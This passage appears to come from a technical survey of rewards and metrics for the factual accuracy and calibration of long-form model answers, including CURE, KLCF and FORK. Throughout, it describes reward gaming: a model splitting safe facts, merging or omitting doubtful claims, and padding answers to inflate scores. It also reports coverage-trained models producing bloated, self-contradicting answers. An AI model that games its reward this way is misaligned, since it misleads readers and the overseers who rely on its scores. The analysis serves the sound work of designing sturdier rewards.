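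| Division of the sentence | Mean expected Brier loss of the biography | Expected precision | Expected reward for this fact, sum of $z-0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "studied physics in Leiden" (0.90) | 0.126 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| "studied" (0.99), "studied physics" (0.95), "studied in Leiden" (0.93) | 0.082 | 0.88 | 1.07 |

The text and the model's knowledge are the same in both rows, yet the mean loss falls by about a third and the reward more than triples. A proper scoring rule can't prevent this, because it only determines which confidence to state for a given claim.

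### Weight, probability and shared errors

Part of the change comes from the extra weight of counting one claim as three. If an extractor listed the original claim three times, the mean loss would fall to 0.112 and the reward would rise to 0.90. This extra weight accounts for about a third of the fall in the loss and nearly four fifths of the rise in the reward. The rest comes from replacing the copies with the three smaller claims.

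Extra weight on a claim can also worsen the score. Three copies of the claim about the prize would raise the biography's mean loss from 0.126 to 0.172. An extractor that divides sentences about prizes more finely than sentences about education therefore makes the same biography look worse.

The remaining change comes from the higher probabilities of the parts. A statement that combines several facts can't be more probable than any one of them, so splitting it can turn a claim that lowers the expected reward into several that raise it. If a claim has a probability of 0.50, each of its two parts has a probability of 0.70, and the deduction per claim is 0.6, the whole claim has an expected reward of −0.10, but the two parts together have an expected reward of +0.20. A fixed deduction per claim therefore sets a meaningful threshold only if the claims are of similar size.

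Claims from the same sentence also tend to share errors. If Visser never studied anywhere, all three claims are false, and the reward for this fact is −1.8 instead of −0.6. Shared errors leave the expected total unchanged but make it more variable. The standard deviation of the number of true claims is 0.30 for the single claim and 0.44 for the three, compared with 0.35 if the three were independent. These figures assume that she studied physics in Leiden if and only if the last two claims are both true. Because of the extra noise, differences in reward during GRPO training depend more on luck and less on answer quality. A calibration error computed from 3,000 related claims is also less certain than one computed from 3,000 independent claims.

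### How much extractors differ

The differences between real extractors are large. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied several of them to the same 6,000 biographies, which twelve models had written about 500 people. They then computed FActScore, the factual precision measure introduced earlier, for each:

| Extractor | Claims per biography | FActScore |
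|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Grammatical parser, with output reworded by a language model | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% |

The finest and the coarsest extractors gave the same average score, so finer splitting doesn't always raise precision. The Leiden calculation assumes a correct verifier and divides only one fairly safe fact. A real extractor also divides false statements, and it may produce some claims that no source would state. For example, the parser turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to confirm.

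The choice of extractor can also change which model scores higher. With FActScore's prompt, GPT-4 scored 55.9% and ChatGPT 52.2%, but with the parser ChatGPT led by 36.8% to 35.6%. That reversal is not too worrying, because the parser is a poor extractor. However, cutting the fixed examples in FActScore's prompt from seven to one also reversed the order of two models. Vicuna 7B fell from 35.2% to 34.9%, while Vicuna 13B rose from 34.1% to 35.7%. A gap of about one point between two models is therefore too small to support a ranking.

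Wanner and colleagues choose between extractors by counting how many claims per biography follow from the sentence they came from. Their own prompt produced 42.3 such claims and the WiCE prompt 20.0. The count excludes invented claims but includes repeated ones, so an extractor could raise its count by repeating claims.

The differences between extractors also depend on the kind of text. In *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), three extractors produced between 3,253 and 3,567 claims from 157 biographies. On 200 answers from LongFact, which covers more abstract subjects, the counts ranged from 5,198 to 10,686. Results on biographies may therefore understate how much the choice of extractor matters on other kinds of text.

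### When small claims lose their meaning

"Studied physics" and "studied in Leiden" don't together imply the original sentence. If Visser studied physics in Delft and law in Leiden, both small claims are true even though the original is false. "She left Leiden because of a quarrel" might also be split into "She left Leiden" and "She had a quarrel", and then nobody checks whether the quarrel was why she left.

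In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works related to formal methods in fact-checking and found no general criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. They add that even a split that preserves truth may lose what a reader would infer from the original claim.

For similar reasons, Gunjal and Durrett argue against using the smallest possible claims. They rewrite claims with just enough added context and call the results "molecular" facts. For example, an extractor could keep "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" whole or divide it into claims about the medal, the event and the date. Dividing it makes it easier to locate an error, but each smaller claim needs context from the others before anyone can check it.

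Adding that context partly undoes the splitting. In the test, 23.4% of claims included at least one other fact from the same answer after rewriting with a simple prompt, compared with 8.5% with a more restrictive prompt. Two pipelines may therefore attach the same confidence to statements with different probabilities, even if both are said to produce atomic claims.

TriQua is designed to keep the context without merging facts. It represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with optional qualifiers such as a date. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the population is the basic statement, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. The verifier receives all three together but marks which part is wrong. If only the year is wrong, one unit out of three is marked wrong, whereas VERISCORE would reject the whole claim.

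Liu and colleagues compared the resulting scores with human scores for ChatGPT biographies. With their main model, scoring the qualifiers separately reduced the average error from 9.2 to 8.2 percentage points. Part of that gain came from counting repeated units only once. For example, when a sentence said that Ronaldo won two trophies at Corinthians, the extractor attached "played for Corinthians" to both trophies, and that unit would otherwise have counted twice. The results were similar for all five models they tested. However, the human scores also count atomic facts, so a measure that counts small units was likely to agree with them better.

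TriQua doesn't use confidences, but its format would suit them. A model could give a high confidence for a population figure and a low one for the year.

### Where splitting helps the verifier

The size of a claim also affects how well a verifier judges it. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) built claims of different sizes by merging human-annotated facts in pairs, up to 16 facts per claim. They measured each verifier's certainty as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most certain at one fact per claim, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model at two, and a fine-tuned T5 model at four.

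Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to split a claim further, and rewarded it for increasing the verifier's certainty. On claims containing two or four facts, certainty was 0.07 higher on average than with existing splitting prompts. Accuracy was 0.12 higher on claims from PerplexityAI, but the gain did not extend to ChatGPT's claims. With retrieved evidence, accuracy on ChatGPT's four-fact claims was 65.2% with the network and 84.4% with FActScore's prompt. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that training can raise certainty without improving accuracy, which they attribute to weak verifiers.

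Another explanation is that the new method mainly made the verifier less strict. In these tests, a claim passes only if all its parts pass. Several of the older methods scored exactly 83.5% on ChatGPT's four-fact claims and 39.2% on PerplexityAI's. A system that rejected every claim would get the same scores if 16.5% of the first set and 60.8% of the second were true. A method that accepts more claims would then do better on PerplexityAI's and worse on ChatGPT's, even if it judged individual facts no better.

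Splitting claims in a rigid way can lower accuracy considerably. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had models look for evidence on who, what, when, where, why and how separately, then combine the findings into a verdict. Across three small models and four datasets, this was less accurate than judging the whole claim directly in ten of the twelve combinations and more accurate in two. The largest drop was on FEVER, a collection of short claims, where Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%.

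Having the model recheck the extracted evidence against the full claim raised that figure to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations that lost accuracy, this step recovered 53.2% of the loss. This suggests that much of the loss came from missing context, which a pipeline can restore while still recording which parts of the claim have evidence.

In nine of the twelve combinations tested, splitting increased the share of accepted claims that a separate model judged to be implied by their cited evidence. But a system can also raise this share by accepting fewer claims, so the improvement may be related to the loss of accuracy.

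TriQua's results on short claims are less dramatic. With evidence supplied and the largest model as verifier, checking the whole claim gave an F1 score of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua, 83.6% for VERISCORE, and 81.1% for an extractor limited to simple triples. Splitting claims scored lower partly because every part must pass. If a verifier independently accepts each true part 95% of the time, it accepts a true four-part claim only 81% of the time.

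Claim-level scoring of long answers gives each claim its own label, which avoids this accumulation of errors. The scorer also has to find its own evidence, and a narrow claim may make a better search query than a long one, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. The case for splitting is therefore strongest for long answers that mix true and false statements. When a claim is short and its evidence is already available, splitting mostly adds opportunities for error.

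### Splitting safe facts and merging doubtful ones

The size of an extractor's claims is an unintended result of its design, but a model that lists its own claims can learn to choose sizes that increase its reward. Suppose an answer contains ten independent facts, six safe ones that each have a 0.95 probability of being true and four doubtful ones that each have a 0.60 probability. The model could split each safe fact into two independent parts with probabilities of about 0.975 each. It could also combine the four doubtful facts into one claim with a probability of about 0.13.

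| Division of the same ten facts | Claims | Expected precision | Mean expected Brier loss | Expected sum of $z-0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per fact | 10 | 81.0% | 0.125 | 2.1 |
| Doubtful facts merged | 7 | 83.3% | 0.057 | 1.6 |
| Safe facts split | 16 | 88.1% | 0.078 | 4.5 |
| Both | 13 | 91.0% | 0.031 | 4.0 |

Merging the four facts into one claim more than halves the mean Brier loss, because the combined claim is almost certainly false and the model can give it a low confidence. The answer is worse for the reader, who can infer little about any one of the facts from a confidence of 0.13 in the whole bundle. A confidence threshold would also delete the bundle, including any true facts in it.

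The sum in the last column is the reward from the last stage of CURE, and merging lowers it here. For two claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected reward is $p_1+p_2-2\varepsilon$ if they are separate and $P(\text{both true})-\varepsilon$ if the model merges them. Merging therefore gives the higher reward only if

$$p_1+p_2-P(\text{both true}) < \varepsilon .$$

The left-hand side is the probability that at least one of the two claims is true. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, two independent claims at 0.30 meet the condition because this probability is 0.51, but the model would score even higher by leaving both out. So CURE's training reward mostly encourages splitting. Merging would help only if the model had to include the doubtful claims, or if the metric were precision or mean Brier loss.

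Liu and Wang check that claims are relevant, verifiable and faithful to the model's reasoning, but describe no check on the size of claims. Their worked example about the Haymarket Riot contains claims of uneven size. The place and date of the riot are separate claims, each with a confidence of 1.0. A single claim, also at 1.0, states that four convicted anarchists were executed, that they were hanged, and that this happened on November 11, 1887. If all of this is true, splitting it into three claims would raise the reward from 0.4 to 1.2.

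The faithfulness check is unlikely to prevent the model from splitting safe facts, because the model also writes the reasoning and can split the facts there in the same way. This does not show that CURE learned to do so. A simple test would be to compare the number of claims per sentence of the final text before and after the last training stage.

### CURE's comparison with other methods

CURE's reported lead over L2RF is also hard to interpret, because CURE's claims come from its own list and the baselines' claims come from VERISCORE. Liu and Wang also copied L2RF's accuracy from the L2RF paper. The published gap therefore combines a difference in accuracy with a difference in how claims are counted. It may understate CURE's advantage if CURE's claims are larger than VERISCORE's, and it overstates that advantage if CURE divides safe facts more finely.

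On FactBench, L2RF had an accuracy of 77.1% and CURE 84.4%. L2RF would also reach 84.4% if each of its true claims counted as 1.6 claims and each false one as a single claim. To close the gap on LongFact and biographies, the factor would have to be 2.4 and 2.2. That is a lot of selective splitting, so selective splitting alone probably doesn't explain CURE's lead.

How the model divides its facts into claims could explain part of CURE's lead of 7.3 to 18.8 points. Average scores differed by only 2.3 points among the prompt-based extractors that Wanner and colleagues compared, but those extractors were not trained to raise the score, whereas CURE's reward acts directly on how the model makes this division.

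Some of CURE's improvement over the untrained model may also come from the change in counting method. On LongFact, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 85.1% after the first round of fine-tuning, which was mainly meant to teach the list format. This step coincided with the change in counting method and accounts for 10.6 of the eventual 15.7 points gained. It also introduced explicit reasoning about uncertainty, so counting need not be the main cause. On biographies, the same step contributed only 5.8 of 20.2 points.

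The gains between CURE's later stages are easier to trust because claims appear to be counted the same way at each of those stages. Running VERISCORE's extractor on CURE's final text would make the comparison with L2RF fairer.

### Fixed extractors and weights

Using one external extractor for every model, instead of letting each model list its own claims, makes comparisons fairer. But a model's wording can still affect how many claims are extracted. If the extractor works sentence by sentence, "She studied physics. She did so in Leiden." will probably yield more claims than the same facts in one sentence. Changing the extractor can also reverse the order of two models, so a ranking is more convincing if it holds with a second extractor.

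A fixed extractor also makes confidences harder to assign. Suppose a model states 0.90 for "studied physics in Leiden" and the extractor produces the three smaller claims. Giving each 0.90 would make the model look underconfident, because their average probability is 0.957. The pipeline would have to give the model the extracted claims and get a new confidence for each, much as *LoVeC* has a model score the sentences of a fixed text.

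Another option is to limit how much a sentence can gain from splitting. This table applies several versions to the Leiden sentence:

| Treatment of the three small claims | Expected reward for this fact | Mean expected Brier loss of the biography |
|---|---|---|
| Count all three | 1.07 | 0.082 |
| Drop "studied", which the others imply | 0.68 | 0.100 |
| Average the three, so the sentence has a weight of 1 | 0.36 | 0.109 |
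| Require all three to be true, with one confidence | 0.30 | 0.126 |

Core drops implied claims to remove repetition and padding, but this removes only about half of the extra reward here. Averaging the scores within a sentence cancels the effect of having more claims, but the parts are still more probable than the whole. Requiring every part to be true restores the original score but hides which part was wrong.

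Giving every sentence the same weight encourages short sentences, since each new sentence adds weight. Giving each topic a fixed weight avoids this. If education counts once in a biography, spreading it over several sentences adds no weight. But the model could cover the topic with an uninformative sentence like "She went to school", and somebody has to decide in advance which topics count.

### Conditional confidences and the chain rule

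The logarithmic score allows a more exact repair. Let $z_1,\dots,z_k$ be the labels of the claims in a fixed order. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\ln P(z_1,\dots,z_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln P(z_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}).$$

If the model states each confidence given the labels of the earlier claims, the sum of the logarithmic scores equals the score for the joint outcome. For Visser, the first confidence is 0.99 that she studied. If she did, the probability that she studied physics is $0.95/0.99=0.960$. If that is also true, the probability that she studied in Leiden is $0.90/0.95=0.947$. When all three claims are true, the total is

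$$\ln 0.99+\ln 0.960+\ln 0.947=-0.105=\ln 0.90,$$

the same as for the single claim. Asking about Leiden before physics would not change the total.

The method also counts a shared error only once. If Visser never studied, the first claim scores $\ln 0.01=-4.6$. The other two claims must then be false, so the model can give each a confidence of 0 and lose no more points. With the unconditional confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.93, the total would be −10.3 instead of −4.6.

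This equality holds only when the scores are summed. Averaging them would again reward splitting, because dividing −0.105 by three gives −0.035. The equality also fails for the Brier loss, even with conditional confidences. When all three claims are true, the summed loss is 0.0045, compared with 0.01 for the single claim.

The two divisions must also distinguish the same outcomes. Scoring "studied physics in Leiden" as a single claim records only whether the whole claim is true, while scoring the three smaller claims also records which part was wrong. An honest model has an expected score of −0.325 on the single claim and −0.442 on the three, because it has to predict more. A model that chose its own claims would therefore score higher by merging them. The chain rule prevents this gaming only if the developer decides beforehand which facts the outcome includes.

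Conditional confidences are also awkward to collect. For three claims, the model would have to state up to seven numbers to cover every combination of earlier labels. The pipeline could instead reveal each label before the model states its next confidence, but the verifier would then have to check the claims one at a time. CURE and *LoVeC* use neither method.

A sum of logarithmic scores still favours an empty answer. The usual remedy is to add a bonus for each true claim and subtract a penalty for every claim, but this makes the total depend on the number of claims again, which loses the benefit of the chain rule. A developer could instead attach the bonus to each fact or topic on a list, as long as the model doesn't write the list.

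## Scoring against questions the model did not choose

Suppose a developer writes three questions about Johanna Visser before the model writes her biography. Was she born in 1891? Did she study physics in Leiden? Did she win the university's gold medal? The developer does not show them to the model. A program reads the finished biography and records its stated confidence that the answer to each question is "yes". If the biography does not address a question, the program uses a *default probability* $d$, which the developer also fixed in advance, so all three questions count towards the score.

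### The price of silence

Leaving a question open now has the same effect as stating $d$. Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the honest one, so silence can't beat honesty either. If the model's probability is $q$, silence adds

$$(q-d)^2$$

to the expected Brier loss. This is the usual price of misreporting, with $d$ in place of the stated confidence.

| Default | Price of omitting the birth year (0.95) | Leiden (0.90) | Prize (0.60) | Mean expected loss without the prize |
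|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.246 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.179 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.129 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.126 |

A biography that answers all three questions honestly has a mean expected loss of 0.126. If a missing answer is scored at a default confidence of 0.2, leaving out the prize raises the mean to 0.179. When the model chose its own claims, the same omission lowered the mean to 0.069.

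Padding also no longer raises the score. "She was a person" answers none of the questions, so adding it leaves the score unchanged, as does splitting the sentence about Leiden into three claims. "She won an award" gives little information about whether she won the gold medal, so a biography that makes only this vaguer claim still loses most of the points it would lose by not mentioning the medal.

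If the default is 0.5, omitting the prize barely worsens the model's expected score, and if it is 0.6, omitting it doesn't worsen the score at all. A default near the model's own probabilities for uncertain claims therefore removes the incentive to include the claims it is most likely to omit. A better default is the probability a reader would assign without the answer. If one in five comparable physicists won the medal, the default is 0.2, and a model that has no further information loses nothing by omitting the claim. On forecasting platforms, the community median can serve as the default for skipped questions.

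With a default of 0, answering a question improves the score by $z-(p-z)^2$ compared with silence. This is the reward that Damani and colleagues use for short answers, but a biography can earn it only on questions from the list. The logarithmic score penalizes silence more heavily when the default is near 0. The penalty for silence about the prize is 0.38 with a default of 0.2 and about 2.1 with a default of 0.01. With a default of 0, the expected penalty is infinite.

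Importance weights also work better when the model doesn't choose the questions. If the model gives the possible drug interaction a probability of 0.30, and a reader who hears nothing about it would assume 0.02, leaving it out lowers the expected score by 0.078. A weight of 10 raises that loss to 0.78. When the model chose its claims, the same weight only gave it more reason to leave the interaction out. A developer who wants short answers can also subtract a penalty for each question the biography answers. With a penalty of 0.1, the model should include the prize if the default probability is 0.2 but omit it if the default is 0.5.

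### Lists that contain only true facts

Most reference sets in use hold facts instead of questions. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced FactRBench, which has 1,096 prompts with lists of facts that a good answer should cover. They took 649 of the prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Four large models answered each of these prompts, and a pipeline extracted the facts, checked them against Google results and kept the supported ones, about 71 per response. The other 447 prompts come from moderated Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, and their facts come from human answers with more than 35 upvotes. All the Reddit questions were posted after January 2024, so the models under test were unlikely to have seen them in training.

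Measuring recall this way avoids F1@K's arbitrary target of $K$ facts. Liu and colleagues tested twelve models this way. They found that larger models within a family generally had better precision and recall, but the most precise models did not always have the highest recall. Liu and Wang, who both worked on FactRBench, later used it to check that CURE's recall stayed competitive with the untrained model's.

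Errors in extracting facts carry over into the reference list. Annotators found that 12.7% of 451 sampled facts from an older extractor were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said the price of gold would fall if demand for jewelry disappeared, but the extractor recorded only that the price would fall. On a reference list, such an item would penalize an answer that got the condition right. VeriFact uses three language models to flag incomplete facts and then rewrites them, which reduced their number by 19.2% compared with the best alternative.

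A more awkward problem is that Llama 3.1 405B helped write the lists and is also one of the models under test. Its new answers probably overlap with its earlier ones, including in what they leave out. Three of the four models that helped write the lists are closed, which may partly explain why closed models tended to have higher recall.

A list of true facts also can't be used to train confidences. If $d$ is 0, every label is 1 and the model states every covered fact with confidence 1, the mean Brier loss under the default rule is one minus recall. Suppose the model puts the gold medal at 0.60. If Visser won it, the medal is on the list and a confidence of 1 scores best. If she didn't, the medal isn't on the list and the claim isn't scored. The model therefore does at least as well by stating 1 as by stating 0.60. The proof that honesty is optimal requires questions whose answers could turn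 out either way, so a developer with a list of facts has to find another way to penalize false claims.

### A checklist from the model's own answers

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines a list of facts with two such penalties. The method, KLCF, prepares its lists before training starts. For each question, the untrained model writes eight answers with high randomness. A smaller model extracts the claims, and a verifier compares each one with ten passages from Wikipedia. The pipeline pools the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant ones. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this filtering reduced about 38 true claims per question to a list of 11.

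During training, a program marks every item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward for recall is the share of all items marked consistent. The reward for precision is the same share among only the items that the answer addresses, so it falls when the answer gets a listed fact wrong. A third reward covers everything else in the answer. A separate model, trained on supported and refuted claims, estimates whether a claim is true, and the reward averages these estimates over the answer.

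If Visser's checklist has three items and the answer already has two right, adding the correct prize raises recall from 2/3 to 1. Naming the wrong prize leaves recall at 2/3 and lowers precision from 1 to 2/3. KLCF's preferred setting weights the two rewards equally, so, leaving the third reward aside, the model should name a prize when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. This calculation doesn't use the model's own confidence, and none of the three rewards would measure whether "probably" fits if the model wrote it before the prize.

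The results for Qwen2.5 14B show the effect of each part. LongWiki is a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the untrained model's.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall@32, LongWiki | Precision, LongWiki | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.532 | 0.473 | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
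| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the most accurate biographies but cut recall on LongWiki nearly in half. The checklist alone kept LongWiki recall up but did not improve precision. Combining the two improved both precision and recall. The win rates are against a pretrained model with no training as an assistant, so they are less impressive than they look.

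The evaluation also doesn't measure whether the answers cover the facts that matter, which is the purpose of a checklist. KLCF trains on particular facts, but Recall@32 is the capped count from F1@K, with $K = 32$.

Another weakness is that the checklists come from the untrained model's own answers. If the model mentions Visser's medal in one answer out of ten, there is a 43% chance that none of its eight answers includes it. The facts a model tends to leave out are therefore the most likely to be missing from its checklist. The researchers accept part of this limitation because they want the model to express what it already knows, not learn new facts. The approach also allows training without searches. With parallel processing, computing the reward took 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 for FActScore. This required about 20 hours of preparation, which later runs can reuse.

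### FORK and the cost of coverage alone

Many developers now train models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt, such as "explains when to see a doctor". The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This penalizes omissions, but it also leads to very long answers, since irrelevant sentences don't lower the reward and each additional one might meet another criterion.

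Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, published in October, measured the damage and proposed a remedy called FORK. Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. FORK splits the answer into $n$ units of about a sentence each. $N_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is necessary, and $C_i$ is 1 if it is factually correct. Then

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad \text{Prec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i, \qquad r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\,\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec}+\text{Rec}} .$$

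With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary harmonic mean, and a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a language model matches each one to the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion has one point of credit, split equally among its sentences. If two sentences both give Visser's birth year, each gets half a point, and a sentence that serves no criterion gets nothing. The grader then sets a minimum credit for that answer, and every sentence below it counts as unnecessary. A trivial or repeated sentence therefore lowers precision, whereas under the default rule it only earns no credit.

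The formula also gives importance weights the right effect. Suppose a rubric asks for Visser's birth year, her studies and her prize, and the answer covers the first two in two correct sentences. With equal weights and $\beta = 1$, its reward is 0.80. Adding the right prize raises this to 1 and adding a wrong one lowers it to 0.67, so naming a prize raises the expected reward if it is more than 40% likely to be right. If the prize has five times the weight of each other item, the reward is 0.44 without a prize, 1 with the right one and 0.40 with a wrong one, and the threshold falls to about 7%. An important claim is then worth including even when it is probably false, which would be sensible if the answer also conveyed the doubt.

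Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 12,519 medical prompts, using rubrics that language models wrote. GPT-5.4 graded the tests. The win rate is again relative to the untrained model.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length relative to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage, plus criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
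| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Training on coverage alone raised recall by 13 points but made the answers much worse. GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. One answer gave advice about a cough, signed off, and then repeated the advice several times. Another solved a calculus problem correctly and then added a "verification" that contradicted the result. Adding two general criteria to the rubric hardly helped, probably because they were only two items on a long list.

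FORK kept most of the gain in coverage without the excess length. With $\beta = 1.25$, recall was 35.8%, the same as for coverage alone, and precision was 49.0%. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the win rate was 74.1%, compared with 7.1% for coverage alone. The gains were smaller on science questions. The win rate rose from 38.6% to 61.5% on the main test set, but recall fell from 64.4% to 58.9% on ResearchQA, an outside benchmark.

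A simple reward for overall preference, similar to the relevance judges used against padding, came close to FORK's win rate. FORK's main advantage is that its answers cover more of the rubric.

The measure of necessity is also partly circular. In one check, Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences that FORK had judged unnecessary, and recall barely fell until 40% of all sentences were gone. But recall was measured as coverage of the same rubric used to decide which sentences were necessary. Deleting a useful warning would not lower recall if no criterion covered it.

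FORK does not use stated confidences, so it can teach a model what to include but not how sure to sound. Under the grader's instructions, a claim hedged with a word such as "may" still asserts a real effect, and the hedge "does not lower the bar" for correctness. This is a reasonable defence against a model that hedges everything. But an answer that gives the drug interaction a probability of 0.30 would get no credit for the number, and the sentence would probably count against it if the grader couldn't confirm the interaction.

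### A reader who has to answer a question

The most complete attempt to combine outside questions with stated confidences is older than all of these methods. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score an answer by what a reader can predict from it. The model writes a paragraph $z$. A reader then receives a question $x$ and uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers. If the true answer is $y$, the model's reward is

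$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y ,$$

where $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability that the reader gave to $y$.

Suppose the question is which prize Visser won. If the biography gives a 60% chance that it was the gold medal and a 20% chance that it was a teaching prize, a reader who believes the biography will forecast the same probabilities. The reward is −0.51 if she won the medal and −1.61 if she won the teaching prize. This method needs a known answer to the question, but it doesn't need an extractor to divide the biography into claims or a verifier to label them. Facts about the history of Leiden add nothing to the reward because they don't help the reader answer the question.

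Training has two stages. In the first, Llama 2 7B writes several paragraphs about a topic, and Claude 2 merges them into a summary that reports how often each claim occurred. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary gives those percentages as confidences. Fine-tuning on the summaries teaches the model to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward described above.

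Human readers would be far too slow for this, so two smaller models do it instead. One lists the answers that the paragraph offers to the question, and the other assigns each a probability. These probabilities might not add up to 1, so Band and colleagues subtract a penalty for the gap. They prove that the rule stays strictly proper if this penalty is large enough. Answers that the paragraph never mentions get a probability of 0. Omitting the correct answer would therefore incur an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so in practice the reward needs a floor. Band and colleagues don't use the logarithmic score in their tests for the same reason, since a single such omission would make the average infinite.

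Band and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA and had a language model turn each into a request for a paragraph. One request describes a famous novel only by a scene in which its young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship. The hidden question asks for the title, *Treasure Island*. The model being trained sees only the request, but it can tell from this what the reader will want to know, so the training hardly tests whether it can choose what to include. The rest of the paragraph isn't scored either, so a false statement about the plot lowers the reward only if it misleads the reader about the title.

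A broader version would prompt the model for "a biography of Johanna Visser" and then draw one question from many. The model would have to cover whatever readers were likely to ask, and each question's frequency would serve as its importance weight. The paper's theory allows for this, since its reader sees the question only after reading the text, but the training data make little use of it.

These are the results with simulated readers, with accuracy first and then calibration error (ECE). SciQ contains science exam questions and BioASQ contains biomedical questions. The model was not trained on either dataset.

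| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | BioASQ | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained for correctness | 63.3%, 0.367 | 56.1%, 0.439 | 38.0%, 0.620 | 39.9%, 0.601 |
| Fine-tuned on summaries | 61.0%, 0.166 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 44.5%, 0.301 |
| The same, then trained with the reader | 64.7%, 0.108 | 56.9%, 0.213 | 38.9%, 0.342 | 46.8%, 0.266 |
| GPT-4 | 78.0%, 0.220 | 66.2%, 0.338 | 62.1%, 0.379 | 71.8%, 0.282 |

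The first row is a weak comparison for calibration because its ECE equals its error rate in every column, as happens when a paragraph contains no doubts and the reader believes it completely. GPT-4's row has the same pattern. The effect of the reader's reward is the change from the second row to the third, where ECE fell on all four tasks and accuracy rose slightly. The model remained badly overconfident on biomedical questions, so the calibration only partly transferred.

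The model had trained only on trivia, so writing biographies was a task its reward had never covered. Band and colleagues again divided the text, using Claude 2 to split biographies of 500 people into claims, convert hedging phrases into numbers and check the claims against Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 46.8%, though the researchers attribute some of this to less precise claims. In its biography of the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne, for example, the model assigns 75% confidence to the claim that he was chief designer for certain teams, and uses "certain" only for the claim that he had a profound impact on the sport. GPT-4 did better when simply asked to state its uncertainty, with 76.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.210.

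Llama 2 is an old model, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The later methods described so far each use half of the idea. LoVeC and CURE train a model to state confidences, but on sentences or claims that the model picks. KLCF and FORK use a fixed list, but don't score confidences.

Combining the two halves would not be hard. KLCF's pipeline already labels some of the untrained model's claims as refuted, but uses those claims only to train its truthfulness model. A developer could put supported and refuted claims on the same list, set a default confidence for those the answer doesn't mention, and apply a proper scoring rule to all of them. Scoring against this list could penalize overconfidence, as long as the developer filtered the list for importance without looking at the labels.

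### What a fixed list costs

Someone has to write the list of facts for each prompt, which is impossible for some prompts. Liu and colleagues removed prompts such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" from FactRBench because no complete set of facts exists for them. This matters less in training than in evaluation, because a model needs lists only for its training prompts. The hope is that its habits carry over to other questions, such as a user's question about an obscure physicist. KLCF's gains on new benchmarks suggest that they can, at least for the number of supported facts.

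If every list of questions about a scientist asks for a birth year, an education and a prize, the model will learn to supply those three and omit everything else, including a plagiarism scandal. A larger pool of questions helps. With 60 questions and a random draw of 10 for each answer, each question has a one in six chance of being scored, so failing to address any of them still lowers the expected score. The model can still learn to omit whatever the pool doesn't cover.

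True content outside the list does not raise the reward, and under FORK it lowers it. Suppose a model has found a correct and important fact about Visser that whoever wrote her list did not know. A reward for supported claims would credit the fact, and so would a careful human reader. Scoring against a list written by other models favours answers close to what those models would have said.

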